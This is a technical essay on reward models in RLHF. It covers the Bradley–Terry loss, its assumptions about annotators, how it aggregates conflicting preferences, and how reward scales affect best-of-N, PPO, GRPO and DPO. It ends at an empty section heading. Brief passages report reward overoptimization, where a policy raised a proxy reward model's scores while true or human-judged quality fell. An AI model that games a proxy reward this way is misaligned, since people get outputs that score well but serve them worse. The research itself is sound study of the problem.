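# Do Reward Models Need the Bradley–Terry Loss?

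## What is a reward model, and what does the Bradley–Terry loss do?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring the answer's quality. Language models are programs that write text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time, and their developers use these scores to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model to give better ones. Reward models are needed because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary, but most people can read two replies and say which they like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

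Turning choices into scores requires a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Its classic use is ranking competitors: each has a strength, and the strengths of any two determine the odds that one beats the other. The same model still ranks chatbots. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe an online arena in which 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. A reward model has far less data on each answer, because nearly every answer is a new competitor that plays a single match. A network therefore has to estimate the answer's strength from its text rather than from its record.

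In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. The team likened the resulting rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the approach to text, with labelers choosing the best of four continuations. The pairwise Bradley–Terry loss is still the default. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it as part of the standard recipe, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used it to train a reward model built on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

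### Collecting comparisons and building the scorer

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer the annotator preferred. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked for the better one. They released more than 64,000 of these comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, sped up collection by having about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team fixed this by keeping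 all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch.

Some teams record ties or how strongly the annotator preferred one answer, but the usual practice is to keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". The annotator may be a prompted language model instead of a person. Human labels are noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%.

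The scorer is a modified language model. A language model reads text from left to right and computes at each token a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, which encodes the text so far. Its last layer turns that vector into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, engineers replace this last layer with a small linear one that outputs a single number. They read the number at the final token, where the hidden state reflects the whole prompt and answer. They commonly start from a model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Some reward models take less compute to train. *OR Else* (2026) reports freezing a one-billion-parameter Llama model and training only a small added network, with about a million parameters, on 8,000 pairs.

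Reward models are usually trained for only one pass over the data, according to Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. But *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a second pass sometimes helped.

Each answer goes through the network alone. The scorer never receives two answers side by side, and the comparison enters only through the loss.

### From choices to a loss

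Bradley and Terry gave each competitor a positive strength p and set the chance that competitor 1 beats competitor 2 at p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Scores that can take any value, negative ones included, are more convenient for a network, so one writes each strength as p = eʳ. Dividing top and bottom by the first term then gives

P(1 beats 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

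where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. What one has to assume about annotators for this formula to hold is a subject of its own.

The loss follows by maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product, over all pairs, of σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum, and changing the sign turns maximising into minimising. For a single pair that leaves

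loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

and training minimises the average of this over the dataset. The two expressions are the same function, and both appear in the literature. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression on a difference of scores.

Suppose the chosen answer scores one point more than the rejected one. The model then gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.269 and the loss 1.313. The two losses differ by exactly 1, which is the gap between the scores, and the same is true for a gap of any size.

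What moves the network is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the scores change:

∂loss/∂r_chosen = −σ(r_rejected − r_chosen)

∂loss/∂r_rejected = +σ(r_rejected − r_chosen)

Gradient descent therefore raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score. The gradient for each score has the same magnitude, which is the probability the model assigned to the rejected response being preferred.

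| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability given to the actual choice | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

When the model already orders a pair correctly by five points, the loss gradient with respect to the scores is about one seventy-fifth as large as for a pair it scores equally. Training therefore focuses on pairs that are close or wrong. This is efficient when the labels are right, but a mislabeled pair is likely to look like a confident error by the model, and its gradient is then close to the maximum. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability of any choice at 5% or more. With that change, the gradient from a label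 that strongly contradicts the scores approaches zero. The usual loss for language models omits this assumption.

### Scores without a zero

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, because (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. Scores of 3 and 2 give the first answer a 73.1% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of −7 and −8. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The constant can differ between prompts, so if every training comparison is between answers to the same prompt, the loss gives no basis for comparing the score of an answer about tax law with that of an answer about cooking.

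The unit of the scale does have a meaning, however. Doubling every score would widen a gap of 1 to 2, which would raise the predicted preference from 73.1% to 88.1%.

Practitioners who want a zero point for reward scores choose one by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations. Each shift adds one constant to all of a model's scores, so it doesn't determine the separate constant for each prompt.

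### What the scores are for

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which means sampling N answers from the language model, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. This involves no training, and only the order of the scores within a prompt matters, but every reply takes N times the computing. Malik and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt in their tests, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used up to 60,000 in an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

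Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. The usual objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. When they weakened the penalty, human judges at first liked the summaries more, then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

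Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this objective. It samples answers, scores them, and compares each score with the reward predicted by another network, the value function. The difference is called the advantage. PPO makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more likely and the others less likely, and it clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one step. The size of the scores matters because doubling them all has the same effect on the objective as halving β.

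The value function is typically about as large as the policy, so PPO needs a lot of memory. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the value function. For each question it samples a group of answers (64 in that paper), subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 receive advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Adding ten to every score or tripling them all leaves these advantages unchanged, so they don't depend on the arbitrary constant or the unit of the scale. But the division also magnifies negligible differences, so scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 give the same four advantages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that contains Lambert's chapter, describes the resulting bias towards questions on which nearly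 all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. It also reports a proposal to drop the division, which would weaken the signal from hard questions that the model only occasionally solves.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, has no separate reward model at all. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the KL-regularised objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then divides by a normalising term Z that depends only on the prompt. Solving this for the reward gives

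r = β log(policy probability / starting probability) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. The loss can therefore use β times the log-ratio of probabilities as the score, and the policy trains directly on preference pairs. DPO is thus the Bradley–Terry loss with the language model as its own implicit reward model. Its gradient also weights each pair by how wrong the current ordering is, and when Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the language model could degenerate. The exact solution also confirms that adding a constant to the scores doesn't change the best policy in reinforcement learning, because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor.

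### How researchers measure a reward model

The most widely used benchmark is RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). It contains prompts in chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and often a checkable reason for the choice, such as a bug in the rejected code. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so random guessing gets half right. The benchmark tests only how a reward model ranks answers written by others, while training a policy depends on the actual scores given to the policy's own answers. RewardBench 2, which in most categories sets one correct answer against three wrong ones, shows how much this can matter. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-N performance. But when they used 17 reward models for PPO, those scoring anywhere from 49.8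 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they were built on a different base model from the policy.

The other common tool is the gold reward model, which stands in for human judgement in experiments that would otherwise need too many human labels. Gao and colleagues treated the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as ground truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then optimise a policy against a small model and check the result with the large one at every stage. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. However, the gold model was itself trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and its labels had none of the inconsistency of human annotators, so a loss that recovers its scores well may work less well on human labels.

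### Labels, loss and use

The term "Bradley–Terry reward model" tends to combine three decisions that a developer can make separately: which labels to collect, which loss to train with, and how to use the scores.

The same labels can be used with different losses. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings and split them into pairs, but the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry to whole rankings, can use a ranking without splitting it, and the developers of the Starling chatbots trained their reward model that way. Someone who has marked solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong can train a classifier on single solutions, or pair a right solution with a wrong one and apply the Bradley–Terry loss. Whichever loss is used, the resulting scores can serve best-of-N, which needs only their order, or PPO, which also responds to the gaps between them. In DPO, the loss and its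 use are harder to separate, because one formula both fits the preferences and trains the policy.

Experiments often change two of these at once. If a model trained on ratings beats a model trained on comparisons, the improvement may come from the ratings and not from the squared-error loss that usually accompanies them. If changing the loss raises a reward model's RewardBench score by two points, the model has become better at ranking answers from other sources, but the PPO results of Malik and colleagues suggest that this may not improve the policy at all.

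## What does Bradley–Terry assume, and what does it learn when the assumptions fail?

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice. That probability is correct only if annotators disagree in a particular way. The early papers on RLHF did not spell out this assumption, but Sun and colleagues did, to determine when the loss is justified.

### The annotators behind the formula

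Sun and colleagues make three assumptions. First, every answer has a fixed true utility r that is the same for every reader. Second, an annotator perceives this utility as r + b, where b is a personal bias towards that answer, and always picks the answer with the higher perceived value. Third, for every prompt and every pair of answers, the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Under these assumptions, the labels are random only because chance decides which annotator receives the pair.

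An annotator prefers answer 1 when r₁ + b₁ > r₂ + b₂, or equivalently when b₂ − b₁ < r₁ − r₂. A standard logistic variable such as b₂ − b₁ falls below t with probability σ(t), so the share of annotators who prefer answer 1 is σ(r₁ − r₂), which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

It is less obvious that the third assumption can hold for three answers at once. The bias gap between A and C is the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C, and two independent logistic variables do not add up to a logistic one. But these gaps are not independent, because both contain the bias towards B. All of them are logistic if each single bias is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that gives values below t a probability of exp(−e^(−t)). If u stands for the perceived value of answer 1, the chance that it exceeds the perceived value of answer 2 is

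P(1 beats 2) = ∫ e^(−(u − r₁)) exp(−e^(−(u − r₁))) · exp(−e^(−(u − r₂))) du

The part before the dot is the density of u, and the part after it is the probability that answer 2 falls below u. Substituting s = e^(−u) leaves an elementary integral from zero to infinity:

P(1 beats 2) = e^(r₁) ∫ exp(−s(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))) ds = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

A normal distribution is the more familiar choice for a bias, and it leads to an older model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. If the bias differences have a standard normal distribution, the probability becomes Φ(r₁ − r₂), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The two models give nearly the same probabilities when the scores are close. With the curves scaled to the same slope at zero, a gap of 1 gives 73.1% under Bradley–Terry and 73.5% under Thurstone. At a gap of 5, however, the weaker answer wins about once in 150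 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 1,150 under Thurstone. Thurstone's loss therefore penalizes a label that contradicts the scores much more heavily, roughly in proportion to the square of the gap, and a few mislabeled pairs can distort the fit more. Nothing about annotators of language models favors the logistic curve in particular. According to Sun and colleagues, people who rate game players settled on it because it fitted better and made the mathematics easier.

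The shape of the curve probably matters less than the assumption that biases have the same spread for every pair. Two paraphrases of one answer appeal to the same tastes, so an annotator's biases towards them should nearly cancel, and even a small difference in quality should produce wide agreement. But a terse answer and a chatty one will divide people even when one is plainly better. Bradley–Terry assigns a gap of 0.41 to a 60–40 split in both cases. It also has no separate probability for "equally good".

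The same formula follows if annotators have no individual biases and each judgment has its own random noise. One label per pair is not enough to distinguish these two explanations. A 60–40 split may mean that 60% of people always prefer the first answer, or that everyone prefers it 60% of the time. Averaging settles a disagreement between people in the first case and removes noise in the second.

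### Learning from one comparison per answer

Even if the assumptions hold, a typical preference dataset looks far too small. Ranking N competitors from random comparisons takes on the order of N log N comparisons. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) recounts that Chen, Gao and Zhang proved in 2022 that a constant times log N comparisons per competitor are enough, so the N log³ N that Sun and colleagues give for the best known methods is out of date. Roughly the same number of random comparisons is needed to link every competitor to every other, directly or indirectly. A dataset of 100,000 preference pairs usually contains 200,000 different answers, for which N log N is about 2.4 million.

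If every answer had its own free score, the loss would be useless on such data, because widening the gap in any pair would always lower the loss and nothing would relate one pair to another. Computing scores from the text avoids this. Springall took a similar approach in 1973, modelling each competitor's strength as a weighted sum of known features. If a neural network replaces the weighted sum, a comparison between two answers about tax law changes weights that also score every other answer.

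Sun and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for this setting. As comparisons accumulate, the network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones. Over most of the feature space, its score differences also approach the true differences in reward, so the scores become correct up to the arbitrary constant. The theorem requires that choices really follow Bradley–Terry, with a true reward that varies smoothly with a fixed embedding of the text (a list of numbers that represents it). The network must have a suitable size and depth, and training must bring its loss close to the lowest that such a network can reach. Near-certain comparisons must also be rare. A score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so estimating a 50% probability as 51% shifts the gap by only 0.04, while estimating 99% as 98% shifts it by 0.70.

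The theorem says what happens in the limit and very little about datasets of realistic size. Apart from logarithmic factors, its error bound shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(1 + a)s / ((1 + a)s + d))

where n is the number of comparisons, s measures how smooth the reward is, a measures how rare near-certain pairs are, and d is the length of the embedding. With s = 2, a = 1 and an embedding of 2,048 numbers, the exponent is −4/2,052, and halving the bound would take 2⁵¹³ times as much data. Real reward models learn far faster than that, presumably because quality depends on a small part of what the embedding records.

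### The answer with the best average

Suppose now that annotators simply have different tastes, which no fixed utility with logistic biases can describe. Developers will still fit the Bradley–Terry loss to their choices. In an idealized case one can work out exactly what it finds: annotators compare every pair of answers to a prompt equally often, the comparisons are unlimited, and the network is flexible enough to give each answer any score. Write P(y beats z) for the actual share of annotators who prefer y to z. At the minimum of the loss its derivative with respect to every score is zero, which means that for each answer y

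Σ [σ(r_y − r_z) − P(y beats z)] = 0

where the sum runs over the other answers z. The fitted model reproduces every answer's average win rate exactly, however badly it predicts individual pairs. This average is the Borda score, and it takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who put forward a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century. The order of the rewards also matches the order of the Borda scores. To see why, let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r_z) over all the answers, y included. It always rises with t, and f(r_y) is y's total of wins plus one half, so a larger total requires a larger reward.

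*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the identity to Ernst Zermelo, whose work on paired comparisons came before Bradley and Terry's. The identity holds exactly because of the sigmoid. In Thurstone's model, the corresponding condition gives some pairs more weight than others, so the average win rates need not match. An ordinary classifier trained on single answers also estimates an average win rate.

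Borda scores and majority votes can rank different answers first. Suppose 55% of raters rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 45% rank B first, C second and A third. A beats each rival 55 to 45, so its Borda score is 0.55. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so its Borda score is 0.725, and C's is 0.225. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks B first. With C's reward set to zero, the fitted rewards are 1.52 for B and 0.99 for A.

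| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 37% |
| A and C | 55% | 73% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong by 18 percentage points, and the errors cancel in each answer's average. The loss is at fault here, because a single score can match all three majorities by ranking A over B over C. That ranking would agree with 70% of the raters' labels, compared with 66.7% for the Bradley–Terry ranking.

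Whether A or B should win is a question of values. No rater puts B last, while 45% put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broad acceptability, and they mention the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. Developers may also be applying a different rule without noticing, because many of them replace a split vote with the majority's label before training. With those labels, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none. The loss then ranks answers by the number of contests won, which is called the Copeland rule in social choice theory, so A comes first even though the raters and the loss are the same.

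The Borda score also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose a language model writes nine near-identical versions of A along with one B and one C. B faces A in nine of its ten comparisons and averages 0.505. Each version of A averages 0.51 and overtakes B, although no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies nearest to it, so that near-copies share one weight. The rewards still depend on how someone chooses to measure the distance between answers.

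### Uneven comparisons and uneven attention

Annotators rarely compare all pairs equally often. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, in general, the loss finds the scores whose predicted probabilities have the smallest average KL divergence from the actual ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In the example with 55% and 45%, comparing A with B five times as often as each of the other pairs is enough to move A to the top. The choice of which answers to show annotators therefore affects which answer the reward model ranks first.

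Bradley–Terry can fit preferences exactly only when odds multiply along a chain. If annotators prefer A to B by 60 to 40 and B to C by 70 to 30, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33, so an exact fit requires them to prefer A to C at odds of 3.5, or 78% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues show that data meet this condition whenever the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. They warn that it may not hold for pairs made by editing a bad answer into a good one, because the two answers depend on each other.

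In a synthetic experiment, they generated choices among 16 items that followed Bradley–Terry, then altered the probabilities to break the model without changing its best-fitting scores. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about equally close to those scores in both conditions. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data fitted the model and 6.6 points when they did not. Part of the 6.6-point error would remain however much data they added.

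Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity, their term for how well the pairs in a dataset determine the score differences that matter at test time. They trained a linear layer on a frozen eight-billion-parameter Llama model with 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, and tested all four reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The Stanford Human Preferences data gave smaller score gaps than two datasets that emphasize safety, but had much higher connectivity. Training on it gave 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% and 74.8% for the safety datasets. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2%, with lower connectivity than the Stanford data but the largest score gaps of the four. This is weak evidence, because there are only four datasets and they differ in many other ways, but it suggests that covering the right comparisons matters as well as the number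 of comparisons.

Even when annotators agree completely about quality, the Bradley–Terry loss can produce the wrong ranking if some differences are harder to notice than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proposes a model in which the log-odds of a choice equal the true reward gap multiplied by an attention factor, plus a default tendency such as favouring whichever answer comes first. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, only the scale of the scores changes. But suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and B's advantage over C is obvious while A's advantage over either takes effort to see. In one version of Xing's example, annotators choose B over C 88% of the time and A over each rival 60% of the time. The majority is correct for every pair, but A's average win rate is 0.60 and B's is 0.64, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first, as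 it did when the raters had different tastes.

### Failures that another loss would share

A near-even split can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better for a reason few annotators noticed. Changing the loss does not distinguish these cases. Xing proves that any set of rewards can explain any set of choice probabilities if annotators' default tendencies can vary freely from pair to pair. Even without that ambiguity, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better scales as 1/(attention × gap)², so halving annotators' attention quadruples the labels required. A good fit does not rule out bias either. If annotators give every concise answer the same small bonus, their choices can follow Bradley–Terry perfectly, and the bonus becomes part of the reward.

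Other failures come from limits on the scorer. The Borda result lets each answer have any score, but a real network scores all answers with the same weights, so fitting some comparisons better can mean fitting others worse. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are linear in fixed features, as when engineers train a single layer on a frozen language model. Such a reward, fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, the hinge loss common in classification, or any strictly convex loss on score differences, can rank two answers the wrong way round even when all annotators prefer the same one. Bradley–Terry never does this when each answer has a free score. The theorem proves only that such cases exist, so how often they occur in practice is an open question.

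No scalar reward can represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose a third of raters prefer A to B to C, a third B to C to A, and a third C to A to B. Each rater is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Whichever answer scores highest, raters prefer another to it two to one. Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Cycles are an extreme case of a general problem, which is that the model has too few parameters. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that n answers have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, while the model has n − 1 free parameters to fit them. For ten answers, that is 45 probabilities and nine parameters. There is some evidence of cycles in human choices. Xing found a cyclic component larger than sampling noise in Chatbot Arena votes, though those votes rank whole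 chatbots over many prompts and are weaker evidence about individual answers.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces the general preference model, which replaces the single score with a vector for each answer. In the simplest version, each vector is a direction on a circle with angle θ, and the log-odds that y beats z are sin(θ_y − θ_z). Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. Longer vectors can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, and the network still processes each answer only once.

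On four small sets of cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues report 100% accuracy for their model and 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry. No scalar reward can exceed 67% on a cycle of three. They built the cycles by switching the criterion from one pair to the next, for instance from honesty to helpfulness, so the result shows that their model can represent cycles, but not how often people's preferences are cyclic. On RewardBench, the best version of their model raised the average from 74.9% to 82.3% with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. These gains must have another source, perhaps the more flexible output layer, because RewardBench tests separate pairs and a single pair cannot contain a cycle.

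The policies are harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model against each kind of preference model and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers with its own. Training against the general preference model gave the higher win rate in all 12 comparisons. It also produced longer answers, by up to 65%, and after the evaluation corrected for length, its win rate was lower in ten of the 12.

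Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that, with vectors of any fixed length, there are cycles for which no answer can beat every member. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward difference to the cyclic term, so an answer with a high enough reward can always beat the whole cycle. The hybrid scored higher on RewardBench 2 than either of the models it combines, with a gain of 1.23% on the small Gemma model. Policies trained with the hybrid also beat earlier ones on length-corrected win rates, but those runs used a new training algorithm as well as a new preference model.

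## Is it enough for a reward model to get the order right?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, because its purpose is to find good answers. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward, such as doubling or cubing it, keeps answers in the same order and so finds the same good ones. In their view, the model therefore doesn't need to predict that, say, 73% of annotators would prefer one answer to another, so it hardly matters that the Bradley–Terry loss can get such predictions wrong. Any loss that gets the order right will do. They point to ordinary neural classifiers, which people use for their accuracy even though the predicted probabilities tend to be overconfident.

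They call the property that a reward model does need order consistency. For any two prompt–answer pairs with different true rewards, the learned reward r̂ must satisfy

(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

so the learned difference always has the same sign as the true one. The definition includes answers to different prompts. Comparisons within prompts cannot secure that much, because they leave a separate arbitrary constant for each prompt, but best-of-N does not need it either.

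The answer depends largely on how developers use the scores. Sun and colleagues claim that order is enough for sampling-based optimisation, which includes best-of-N, and for contextual bandits, a simplified form of reinforcement learning with one choice per situation. The abstract of the published version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), is less careful and still refers to "downstream optimization" in general.

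### What agreement with noisy labels guarantees

Nobody observes the true order, so a developer can only check a model against annotators' labels. Sun and colleagues define the objective as

P(Ĥ = h)

where h is +1 if the annotator chose the first answer and −1 otherwise, and Ĥ is the model's ordering in the same code. They assume that annotators label a pair correctly with a probability ξ of at least one half, which rises with the gap between the true rewards. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone annotators both fit this description.

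Their Proposition 9 then uses how often the model matches the annotators' labels to bound how often it orders comparisons correctly. Suppose the model matches the labels with probability at least 1 − δε, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and ε is below 3/20. Suppose also that, for all but a share κ of comparisons, annotators are right with probability at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε. Then the model orders a share of at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of the comparisons correctly.

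Even a perfect ranking disagrees with wrong labels, and this limits the guarantee. If a share e of labels is wrong, every model disagrees with at least a share e of fresh labels on average, so δε is at least e. The guarantee is then strongest at ε = √e/2 and δ = 2√e, where it equals 1 − 4√e − κ. With 5% of labels wrong, the guarantee is about 0.11 − κ, and κ is zero only if annotators are at least 93.5% reliable on every pair. Once 6.25% of labels are wrong, the bound guarantees nothing.

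Human labels are worse than that. The InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of about 16% if they erred independently and equally often on every pair. No model can satisfy the premise at that rate, because δε has to stay below 15%. Sun and colleagues also give an illustration that assumes normally distributed rewards. In its four settings, 67% to 84% of the labels would be correct, which is also too few for any model to satisfy the premise.

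Sun and colleagues' proof gives a weaker guarantee than their idea supports. Under the stated conditions, the algebra yields 1 − 2ε at the step where they write 1 − 4ε. Correcting this would raise the guarantee at 5% label error to about 0.37 − κ. A simpler argument gives a much stronger guarantee. A model can misorder a pair only if the annotator mislabeled it or the model disagrees with the label, so the share of misordered pairs is at most the label error plus the disagreement. If 5% of labels are wrong and the model disagrees with 5% of labels, it must order at least 90% of pairs correctly, whatever κ is.

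Suppose each label's error is independent of the model's ranking. If annotators label a pair correctly with probability ξ, a model that orders the pair correctly disagrees with a share 1 − ξ of fresh labels, and a model that orders it wrongly disagrees with a share ξ. If ξ is 84% for every pair and a model disagrees with 20% of the labels, it misorders only (0.20 − 0.16)/(0.84 − 0.16), or about 6%, of the pairs. Noisy labels can therefore identify the right order if annotators do better than chance on every pair. A bias that most annotators share would violate that condition.

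None of this is a reason to prefer the Bradley–Terry loss. The guarantee applies to any ranking that agrees with the labels, and minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss does not always produce the ranking that agrees most, as the earlier example with 55% and 45% of raters showed.

### One ranking, different policies

Best-of-N is the use that suits the argument best. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, give the probability that the procedure returns a particular answer as

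N × π × C^(N−1)

where π is the policy's probability of writing the answer and C is the share of the policy's answers that score lower. The formula assumes that no two answers tie and that each single answer is improbable. An increasing transformation of the scores leaves C unchanged, and therefore the outcome as well.

A ranking that is right for most pairs, but not all, can still fail. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. If a reward model orders fifteen of the answers correctly but gives the worst one the highest score, it gets 105 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, yet best-of-16 returns the worst answer. Accuracy can be this high because average order consistency counts all pairs equally, while best-of-N depends only on which answer scores highest.

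Reinforcement learning can go wrong even when the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but the reward model has learned the cubes of those rewards, 0, 1 and 8. The starting policy chooses each answer a third of the time, and the KL coefficient β is 1.

| Use of the scores | True rewards 0, 1, 2 | Cubed rewards 0, 1, 8 |
|---|---|---|
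| Answer that best-of-N prefers | Third | Third |
| Optimal KL-regularised policy | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.0003, 0.0009, 0.9988 |
| GRPO advantages | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −0.84, −0.56, 1.40 |

The KL-regularised policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β), so a gap of 7 between the top two answers has a far greater effect than a gap of 1. The policy trained on cubes earns a higher average true reward, 2.00 against 1.58, but moves much further from the starting policy. After subtracting the KL penalty, training on the true rewards achieves 1.31 and training on the cubes achieves 0.91, which is less than the untrained policy's 1.00. Adjusting β only partly fixes this. With β at 5, training on the cubes gives the worst, middle and best answers probabilities of 0.14, 0.17 and 0.69, so the middle answer is still only slightly more likely than the worst.

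Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change GRPO's advantages, but changing the relative sizes of the gaps between scores does. If three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the middle answer's advantage is zero because its reward equals the average. Cubing the rewards keeps their order but raises the average from 1 to 3, so GRPO now discourages the middle answer about two thirds as strongly as the worst.

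Both examples arise because a policy chooses its answers at random, and reinforcement learning maximises its average reward. Suppose one policy always earns 1 and another earns 0 or 2 with equal probability, so both average 1. If the reward model has learned the cubes of these rewards, the second policy looks better, averaging 4 compared with 1. If it has learned the square roots, the second policy looks worse, averaging 0.71 compared with 1. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that two reward functions rank all policies by average reward in the same way only if one equals a times the other plus b, where a is a single positive number for all prompts and b may differ from prompt to prompt. Changing the relative size of the gaps between rewards therefore changes how some policies rank, even if the order of the answers stays the same.

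### Whether Bradley–Terry gaps are the right gaps

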